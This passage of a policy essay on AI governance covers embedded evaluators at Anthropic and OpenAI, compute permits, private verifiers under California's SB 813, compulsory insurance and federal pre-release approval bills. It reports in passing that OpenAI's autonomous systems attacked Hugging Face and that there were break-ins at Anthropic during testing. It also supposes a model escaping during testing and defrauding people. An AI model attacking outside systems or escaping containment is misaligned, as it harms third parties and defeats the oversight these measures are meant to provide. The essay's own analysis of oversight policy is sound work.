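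Some examiners also grew too close to the banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. His report described staff who were reluctant to challenge the banks or their own superiors, and one said that capture had set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 and said it was because she refused to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded meetings, and the tapes, broadcast in 2014, included supervisors hesitating to press the bank.

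These are stories about failures, which attract more attention than losses that examiners prevented. Better evidence comes from 1983, when the office supervising savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its supervisory staff refused to move. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that examinations became less frequent and that the savings banks took more risks than similar ones elsewhere. The move had nothing to do with how risky the banks were, so the loss of supervision was probably the cause. This supports frequent examination, but it is weaker evidence on whether examiners should be based in the bank, the arrangement most open to capture. Regulators limit that danger by moving lead examiners to another bank, typically after about five years.

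### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the banking precedent in September 2026 in proposing that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Besides the break-ins at Anthropic, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Evaluators had usually tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

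In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to its internal systems, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They have company equipment, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They don't see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the models' internal design. Anthropic usually withholds the design because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with competitors and could leak it by accident, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

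In one of METR's first reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, though the company removed nothing. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably detect a high risk.

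A second assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, drew on much more internal evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

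Even so, the access led to a public disagreement. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider would have struggled to make that case without internal data.

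### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research gives its terms in more detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as does Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

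| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | No veto | Employees' remarks only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
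| Redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | The access it actually had | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce can, however, take disputes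 to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

The companies can end all of these arrangements. The Apollo and Transluce pilots expire unless OpenAI agrees to more, and although Anthropic describes METR's access as continuing, no law obliges it to keep METR's team. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raised this objection before Anthropic published its terms, and the terms do not resolve it. Gyges also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Some AI evaluators therefore start out with the kind of closeness that bank examiners developed over time with the people they examined.

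Funding is another weakness. METR and other nonprofits are discussing with Anthropic how to pay for some of their resident work themselves, and Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI. But according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for similar work and says pooled or government money would be better. Banks also pay for their examiners, but they can't choose whether to pay or who examines them.

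### Both instruments against the seven factors

| Factor | AI sandboxes | Resident evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the existing method | No | Partly, since tests of finished models missed earlier problems |
| Crisis | No | Partly, the break-ins of 2026 |
| Advocacy coalition | Partly | Yes, evaluators, researchers and some developers |
| Pilot | Yes, including financial sandboxes | Yes, but only since October 2026 |
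| Academic framing | Partly | Partly, mostly the comparison with banks |
| Gains for established players or the treasury | Yes, relief from rules | Partly, credibility for companies that take part |
| Measurability | Yes for narrow products, no for frontier models | Weak |

Sandboxes have the factor that best separated earlier successes from failures, and they threaten few people. They will probably keep spreading whether or not regulators learn much from them.

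The main doubt about resident evaluators is whether the risks they assess can be measured. A regulator can easily check whether evaluators have office space and system access, but not whether their conclusions are right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A bank examiner can at least compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Defenders could answer that no one will develop such methods without seeing the internal evidence. That seems right, but it supports a period of experiment more than an immediate duty to pass an audit.

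### From voluntary trial to legal requirement

The EU already requires its member governments to set up AI sandboxes, but no company has to enter one. A successful test becomes law when legislators change the rule that the test suspended. In Utah, this would mean allowing an AI to prescribe acne cream without a special agreement.

Resident evaluators could become compulsory in the same way as company safety frameworks, which California required after leading developers had written their own. Two developers have now accepted resident evaluators, but on quite different terms, and a law would be easier to write if those terms converged. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, for describing the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce is using it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support resident evaluators with money, access and guarantees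 of independence.

Companies that host resident evaluators stand to gain if the law makes competitors do the same, and Anthropic says every frontier developer should. Companies that don't host them would have reason to resist. Legislators might therefore start by requiring companies to disclose whether they have resident evaluators and on what terms, since California already makes developers disclose any use of outside audits. A stricter law would have to stop companies from ending access when they dislike a finding, and fund the evaluators with money the companies don't control. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further and send government evaluators into the companies.

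A serious accident could speed this up, especially if evaluators had warned of it and the company had redacted the warning. A company that expelled its evaluators after a critical report might have the same effect. If the trials run without incident, companies will have less reason to accept a legal duty and legislators less reason to impose one.

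## Tradable compute permits, private regulators and compulsory insurance

Resident evaluators can tell the public about a developer's risks, but a bad report doesn't directly cost the developer money. Other reformers want unsafe work to cost more than safe work. They propose making developers buy permits for large training runs, rewarding developers who pass a private regulator's checks, or requiring developers to insure against the harm they might do.

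### Permits for compute

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes cap-and-trade for the largest training runs. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes and set the cap for each period. Independent evaluations of a developer's safeguards would raise or lower the number of permits each run needs. The regulator would audit at random, and penalties would grow for repeat offenders.

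Christoph gives no figures, so those in this example are invented. Suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations and costs $1 million. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would ordinarily need 100 permits. Evaluators might multiply that requirement by 0.8 if they find strong safeguards, or by 1.5 if they find weak ones, so the developer would need either 80 permits or 150. Strong safeguards would therefore save it $70 million compared with weak ones. As with sulphur allowances, giving every developer the same number of free permits would not change the saving.

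Because of the multiplier, the cap limits estimated risk rather than compute, so it works only if the estimates are right. With 1,000 permits in circulation, developers rated safe could carry out 12 runs of this size, and developers rated unsafe only six. Evaluators would also come under pressure, since a lenient rating could be worth $70 million. Christoph compares the scheme to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Those rules also show the danger, because before 2008 they treated many highly rated mortgage securities as safe.

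Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would use the same instrument to reduce the electricity AI uses and help universities and small companies compete, and they expect safety to benefit only indirectly. They would cap the computing power that companies use to run finished models for customers, but not to train them, because they think a cap on training would damage research. They estimate that OpenAI's models perform around 10^27 operations a year answering users, roughly as many as it takes to train one of the largest models.

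Under one proposal for tradable compute permits, the government sets a benchmark for the electricity each operation should need and gives each company enough free allowances to cover its operations at that rate. Suppose the benchmark is 10 units of electricity per batch of operations, and two companies each run 100 batches. Both receive 1,000 allowances. The company that uses 8 units per batch needs only 800 and can sell 200, while the company that uses 12 has to buy 200.

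Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies would compute less under the scheme. In their model, a company that performs *x* operations reduces its model's errors to *x*^(−*k*), and each operation costs *a*. Its best choice is

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

If each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*, the cost rises to *a* + *b* and the best choice falls to

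*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, for example, the company halves its computing. But the proof assumes a fixed allocation. Under the benchmark, a company that computes more receives more allowances, and one that exactly meets the benchmark receives as many as it uses. That company would still have a reason to use less electricity per operation, but hardly any reason to perform fewer operations. Total computing could keep growing, as total emissions can under an intensity-based carbon market.

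### Compute is not carbon

Compute is easier to count than most things regulators care about. Cloud companies already meter and bill for it, as Christoph points out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that developers can measure it before training starts and outsiders can verify it. But a developer that trains in its own data centres, as Google does, gets no bill from another company, so the regulator would lack the outside records the EPA could consult in the lead programme.

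The small number of traders is a bigger problem. The Acid Rain Program covered thousands of generating units, whereas a handful of developers train nearly all frontier models. In such a small market, one company could buy up permits to keep rivals out. Utilities mostly served separate regions, so selling allowances rarely helped a competitor, but a frontier developer that sold permits would help a rival train its models. For the same reason, airlines seldom sold their landing slots.

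Developers might also split their training runs. If permits were required only above 10^26 operations, a company could stop at 9 × 10^25 and call the rest of the training a separate run. The regulator would have to add up all the compute that went into a model, perhaps including the compute behind other models that generated its training data. Christoph acknowledges this problem and the risk that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance. Companies could also avoid a national cap by moving abroad. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and propose giving allowances away free partly to prevent it.

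The most serious difficulty is that the harm done by a given amount of compute changes over time. A ton of sulphur dioxide did about as much damage in 2005 as in 1995, but better algorithms let AI developers do more with the same compute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), puts the gain at about 400 percent a year. If that means a fourfold gain, a model that needs 10^26 operations this year would need 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. The regulator would have to cut the cap by three-quarters every year to hold AI abilities steady.

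Much of a system's ability also comes from outside the original training run. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan note that developers combine several models with other software, and warn that rules triggered by training compute may soon be out of date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. It supports using compute to select models for closer study, but not to settle high-stakes decisions directly. Under a permit price, compute would come closer to settling such decisions directly.

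Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and sees permits as one of several layers of regulation. He argues that an imperfect price is better than none, and that Europe's carbon market also began badly before regulators tightened its cap. The reply is reasonable, but Europe could tighten its cap slowly because a ton of carbon dioxide stayed the same.

Compute permits chiefly lack an advocacy coalition. Neither proposal comes with a draft bill, and people who want safety would design a different market from people who want cheaper access for small firms. The possible gains are uncertain. Free permits would be worth a lot to the leading developers if the permits also kept newcomers out, while auctioned permits would raise public money. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a public fund to share the wealth from AI, and permit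 sales could help pay for one.

### Regulators for hire

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. Government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark hoped to bring private money and expertise into a field where government has little of either.

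Participation in Ball's framework is voluntary. A developer that submits to a government-approved private body and meets its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with its models. It would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people. Ball argues that nobody can sue the telephone company when a criminal uses the phone to commit fraud, and that general intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. He also imagines someone selling water that gives apes human intelligence, and says that making the seller liable for everything people ever did with that intelligence would soon leave no one selling it.

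Critics object to the legal protection that certification would bring. The first version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, gave a certified AI product a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, told the committee that "granting immunity erases the very purpose of civil justice" and that courts can already take good private standards into account.

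Legislators weakened the protection at each stage. In April 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken proper care unless there was evidence to the contrary. The law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

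| Measure | Who approves the verifiers | Must developers use them? | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as introduced, California | Attorney general | No | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Amended |
| SB 813 as signed, California | Government Operations Agency | No | Evidence only | Rules due by January 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | No | Evidence in private lawsuits only | Starts July 2027 |
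| House Bill 628, Ohio | Attorney general | No | Presumption against liability | In a House committee |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft | A federal AI centre | Yes, twice a year for large developers | Failures go to the attorney general | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Illinois audit law | No licensing system | Yes, once a year for large developers | Auditors report on compliance | Audits start January 2028 |

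Under Connecticut's law, verification creates neither a presumption nor a defence, according to Freshfields' *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws* (2026). The law grew partly out of Governor Ned Lamont's priorities, which were missing from a similar bill that died under threat of a veto in 2025. Lamont signed the new law in May 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026)). The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Ohio's bill comes closest to what Ball wanted. The attorney general would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences, according to Ohio Legislature analysts. The bill had not left committee by the latest record on the Ohio House's *House Bill 628* page.

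### Shopping for a lenient certifier

California will license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI developers. Developers may pay them at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The state can suspend or remove a verifier for conflicts of interest, poor records or misleading reports. Even with these rules, a verifier that fails too many clients may lose business, and the Senate committee warned of a "race to the bottom" for this reason. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

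Shopping around for a verifier can get a model that should fail approved, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each verifier has a 20 percent chance of missing the model's problem. A developer that can try five verifiers, the number Connecticut allows, and hide the failed attempts has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one pass. The real figure would probably be lower, because verifiers that use similar tests would tend to miss the same problems. A simple remedy is to make developers disclose every attempt. California's law requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and funding, but not on which models they failed.

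Supporters of private regulation answer that government inspectors would do worse. Academics and campaigners wrote in an open letter, which the Senate committee quoted, that the speed of change "complicates traditional government agencies' ability to regulate". Ball wants several private bodies so that different methods can compete, and his framework includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But competition improves standards only if somebody can tell a good verifier from a lenient one, and because catastrophes are rare, the difference might take years to show.

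Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for these laws, sponsored SB 813. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his framework. In 2025 the Senate committee described Fathom as hoping to become a verifier itself. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from companies. Even so, it closely fits the theory of instrument constituencies, because it promotes an instrument that would give it work.

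### What got SB 813 through

In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) listed several earlier bills with audit requirements, including SB 53, and found that none had become law with the requirement intact. It also reported business groups' complaints that AI auditors had neither common standards nor professional licences. The bill addressed part of this complaint by dealing with the auditors before requiring anyone to hire them.

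Amendments also removed most of what the bill's opponents disliked. A June 2026 version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires an existing agency to consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it passed the final one 37 to 0.

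OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors. Both companies had also supported the Illinois law, although, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), it requires annual audits. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's rules for choosing verifiers are due by the same day, so audits in Illinois may have to start before anyone has tested California's criteria.

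When McNerney welcomed the signing, he cited what "just this week we learned" about the dangers of powerful AI (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). That news can explain little more than the publicity, because the bill was already 18 months old and the final vote came before that week.

Measurability is the missing factor for private regulators. Hadfield and Clark's plan requires outcomes that government can check, but neither verifiers nor resident evaluators have settled methods for measuring risk. California's law postpones the question by asking a state agency to find credible methods by 2028. The law has legal authority, but it will not count as adopted until the agency designates a verifier.

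### Making developers buy insurance

Lawsuits can make companies careful only if the companies can pay the damages. Suppose an AI product has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected harm of $2 million a year. If the developer is worth only $200 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $400,000 a year and it has too little reason to be careful. A law that required $1 billion of insurance would make the developer pay a premium of at least $2 million a year. If it halved the risk and the insurer could verify this, the premium could fall by about $1 million.

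The insurer would then act as a kind of private regulator that loses money if it is too lenient. This incentive is the main attraction for advocates such as the law professor Gabriel Weil, who has proposed combining compulsory insurance with larger damages for risks that no insurer can cover. Bornstein and Bedi cite earlier work by Anat Lior, who also saw insurance as a way to reduce AI's risks and compensate its victims.

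Critics doubt that insurers could price the risk. Ball points to the 1980s, when broader liability rules made American insurers so uncertain that day-care centres, town governments, and makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to get cover. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the safety standards. "One case, one court, one bad ruling" could delay American AI by months while China catches up, he writes.

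In 2026 insurers were both excluding AI and selling cover for it. In January, the standard policy forms that many American insurers use began to include optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Some insurers had written their own, broader exclusions. Specialists sold policies against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong answers or a product performing worse than its maker promised. The German insurer Munich Re has offered such cover since 2018.

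Insurers are cautious because AI failures may all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million fire in any year. It can expect about 100 fires and $100 million in claims, and will seldom face much more. Now suppose the same shops all rely on one AI model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing everywhere and costing each shop $1 million. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion.

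### Catastrophe bonds and the state

Investors can carry some losses that are too large for insurers. In a catastrophe bond, they put money into a trust and receive interest plus a premium. If a defined disaster happens, the money pays for the damage. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bond expires. Suppose a developer arranged a $200 million bond that paid investors an extra 5 percent, or $10 million a year. Investors would break even if the chance of disaster were about 5 percent a year, so the premium would also show how dangerous they thought the developer was, much as a prediction market would.

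Nearly all existing catastrophe bonds cover natural disasters, where the trigger can be something like a hurricane's wind speed. An AI disaster is much harder to define in advance. If a criminal used an AI model to help shut down a power grid, lawyers could argue for years about whether the model had caused the blackout. The size of the market is a larger problem. All catastrophe bonds together were worth only a little over $50 billion in 2025, and the worst harms that AI researchers discuss would cost far more.

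Beyond some level, therefore, the state has to be the insurer, as it has been for American nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers would jointly cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, while a government study had put the possible property damage from a severe accident as high as $7 billion. Manufacturers would not build reactors on those terms. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which it meant to last ten years. The Act required operators to buy the private cover, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and limited total liability to $560 million.

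Congress has repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson Act, most recently until 2065. From 1975 it gradually replaced the government's promise of compensation with shared industry cover, to which every reactor operator must contribute if any reactor has an accident that exceeds its private insurance. The combined sum is now about $16 billion. Insurers paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the private layer, so the shared layer has not yet been used. Critics call the act's limit on industry liability a hidden subsidy, because the public would bear any loss above it.

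The shared layer is the most promising part to copy. If each of five frontier developers owed $4 billion after a disaster at any one of them, victims would have $20 billion and every developer would have a reason to worry about the others' safety. But companies with few rivals might also use this as a reason to demand that smaller ones stay out.

The missing factor here is a gain for established firms. The nuclear industry accepted compulsory insurance because it came with a limit on liability, and firms would not build without that limit. AI developers are already building without one, and an insurance duty on its own would only add to their costs, so they have no reason to ask for it. They might accept it in return for a cap on liability, but the fight over SB 813 suggests that many legislators would resist.

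### The three proposals against the seven factors

| Factor | Compute permits | Private regulators | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of the existing method | No | Partly, since agencies lack technical staff | Partly, as ordinary policies start to exclude AI |
| Crisis | No | Partly, the incidents of 2026 | No |
| Advocacy coalition | No | Yes | Weak, mostly scholars |
| Pilot | No | Not yet, Connecticut's starts in 2027 | No |
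| Academic framing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gains for established players or the treasury | Possible, from free permits or auction revenue | Partly, credibility and evidence in court | No, unless the law also limits liability |
| Measurability | Yes for compute, no for risk | Weak | Weak, with few past claims |

As the last row of the table shows, all three instruments lack a reliable method for estimating how dangerous a particular model is. Christoph's multiplier, a verifier's certificate and an insurer's premium each depend on such an estimate. Of the three, only private regulation has legislation and a timetable behind the search for a method.

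## Approval before release, limits on capability growth and location checks on chips

A developer that fails a private verifier's checks or pays a high insurance premium can still release its model. Several proposals before Congress would let a government official prevent a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) single out three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

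### Three federal bills

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Stage | Revision of a July 2026 bill | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft, 2 December 2026 |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
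| What a developer must do before release | Nothing set by binding federal safety standards | Get approval | Meet government safety standards |
| Power to limit the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Stricter state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte led, scaled duties such as audits and incident reports to the developer's size and set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision, but the two are still talking. The head of Fathom, the group behind California's verifier law, praised the bill for relying on "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases.

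The MONITOR Act is a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

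The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, requiring evaluators to test a model before the company uses it internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment, which would be September 2028 if the bill became law in March 2027.

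As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups signed a letter, published by the Washington campaign group ARI (2026), asking for binding standards written by government and for states to keep the right to go further. All three December bills leave stricter state laws alone, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

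The level of danger that justifies a block matters as much as who may order it. Anthropic circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. The bill would allow a block only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would have to forecast such harm before the model's release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. A company spokesperson defended the draft's contents as sensible policies.

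None of these measures is close to a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Drug approval and two disasters

American drug law is the best-known case of approval before release, and disasters shaped it twice. The 1906 law let the government act against mislabelled drugs but did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped draft a replacement. Patent medicine makers and newspapers that carried their advertisements fought the bill, and it stalled for more than four years.

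In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had tested the mixture for flavour but not for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938.

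The second disaster, caused by the sedative thalidomide, rescued a bill about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the cost of medicines in 1959, and in 1961 he proposed making companies license their patents to competitors and prove that their drugs worked. By July 1962 the bill was in trouble. That month the Washington Post reported how close thalidomide had come to American pharmacies. Thousands of babies abroad had been born with severe defects after their mothers took the drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up its approval because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Congress passed an amended bill that autumn.

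| Provision | When it was first drafted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection, control of false claims on labels | 1933, before the sulfanilamide deaths | In the 1938 law |
| Evidence of safety before sale | After the deaths | In the 1938 law |
| Patent licences for competitors | 1961, before the thalidomide scandal | Dropped |
| Proof that a drug works | 1961, before the scandal | In the 1962 law |
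| Patients' consent to take experimental drugs | After the scandal | In the 1962 law |

Kingdon's theory predicts that governments respond to a crisis with a remedy that specialists have already prepared. The 1962 law fits, even though its remedy, requiring proof that drugs work, did not match the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the 1938 safety rule had already kept it off the US market. The 1938 law fits less well, because its most important clause was new. Congress did have a model in a 1902 law that required makers of vaccines and serums to hold federal licences, passed after contaminated antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis.

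Disasters do not always lead to approval rules. In 1989 contaminated L-tryptophan, a food supplement, made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed over 30. Five years later, after a large campaign by supplement makers and their customers, Congress passed a law that still let companies sell most supplements without prior approval.

Some proposals for regulating AI already exist and could be taken up after a crisis. OpenAI publicly favoured licensing frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS, and a California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. In July 2026, after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues proposed a similar federal bill. It would let Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).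 Another representative wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act because of the same attack, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

Thalidomide also showed that a check before sale can come too late. While its application was pending, the manufacturer supplied the drug to doctors for experimental use, and they gave it to about 20,000 Americans. The 1962 law therefore gave the FDA control over drug trials. The AI break-ins of 2026 also happened during testing, so an approval rule that applies only from release, like the MONITOR Act's, would not have covered them. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use come closer to addressing the problem.

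### The cost of waiting

Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, from about 40 a year to 16, and that patients had lost far more from missing medicines than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Part of that fall had begun before 1962, and Britain, which had lighter rules, also saw a decline. Many of the older drugs were also of little value to patients, since the FDA found about three in ten ineffective when it reviewed some 3,400 products it had approved before 1962.

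Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster under the same rules. Economists led by Tomas Philipson estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate for the years lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000. Much of the harm from approval rules therefore came from slow review, which more funding could speed up.

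An AI regulator would face the same problem. If it can finish four reviews a quarter and developers submit five models, eight models will be waiting after two years, which is six months of work. If models can go on sale automatically after a deadline, as drugs could under the 1938 law, a staff shortage lets some be sold without a completed review. But if every model needs approval first, the shortage delays all developers.

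The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier plan for checks before release, which it says would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the MONITOR Act's.

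The case for requiring approval before release is strongest when the harm would fall on third parties and couldn't be undone, as when someone has copied a model's weights. The best argument against it is that AI evaluators have no method comparable to the controlled trials FDA reviewers can use, so they may delay useful models without catching dangerous ones. Officials also have a reason to delay, because it is usually easier to identify the people harmed by a bad approval than those who would have benefited from an earlier one.

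### Limits on the pace of development

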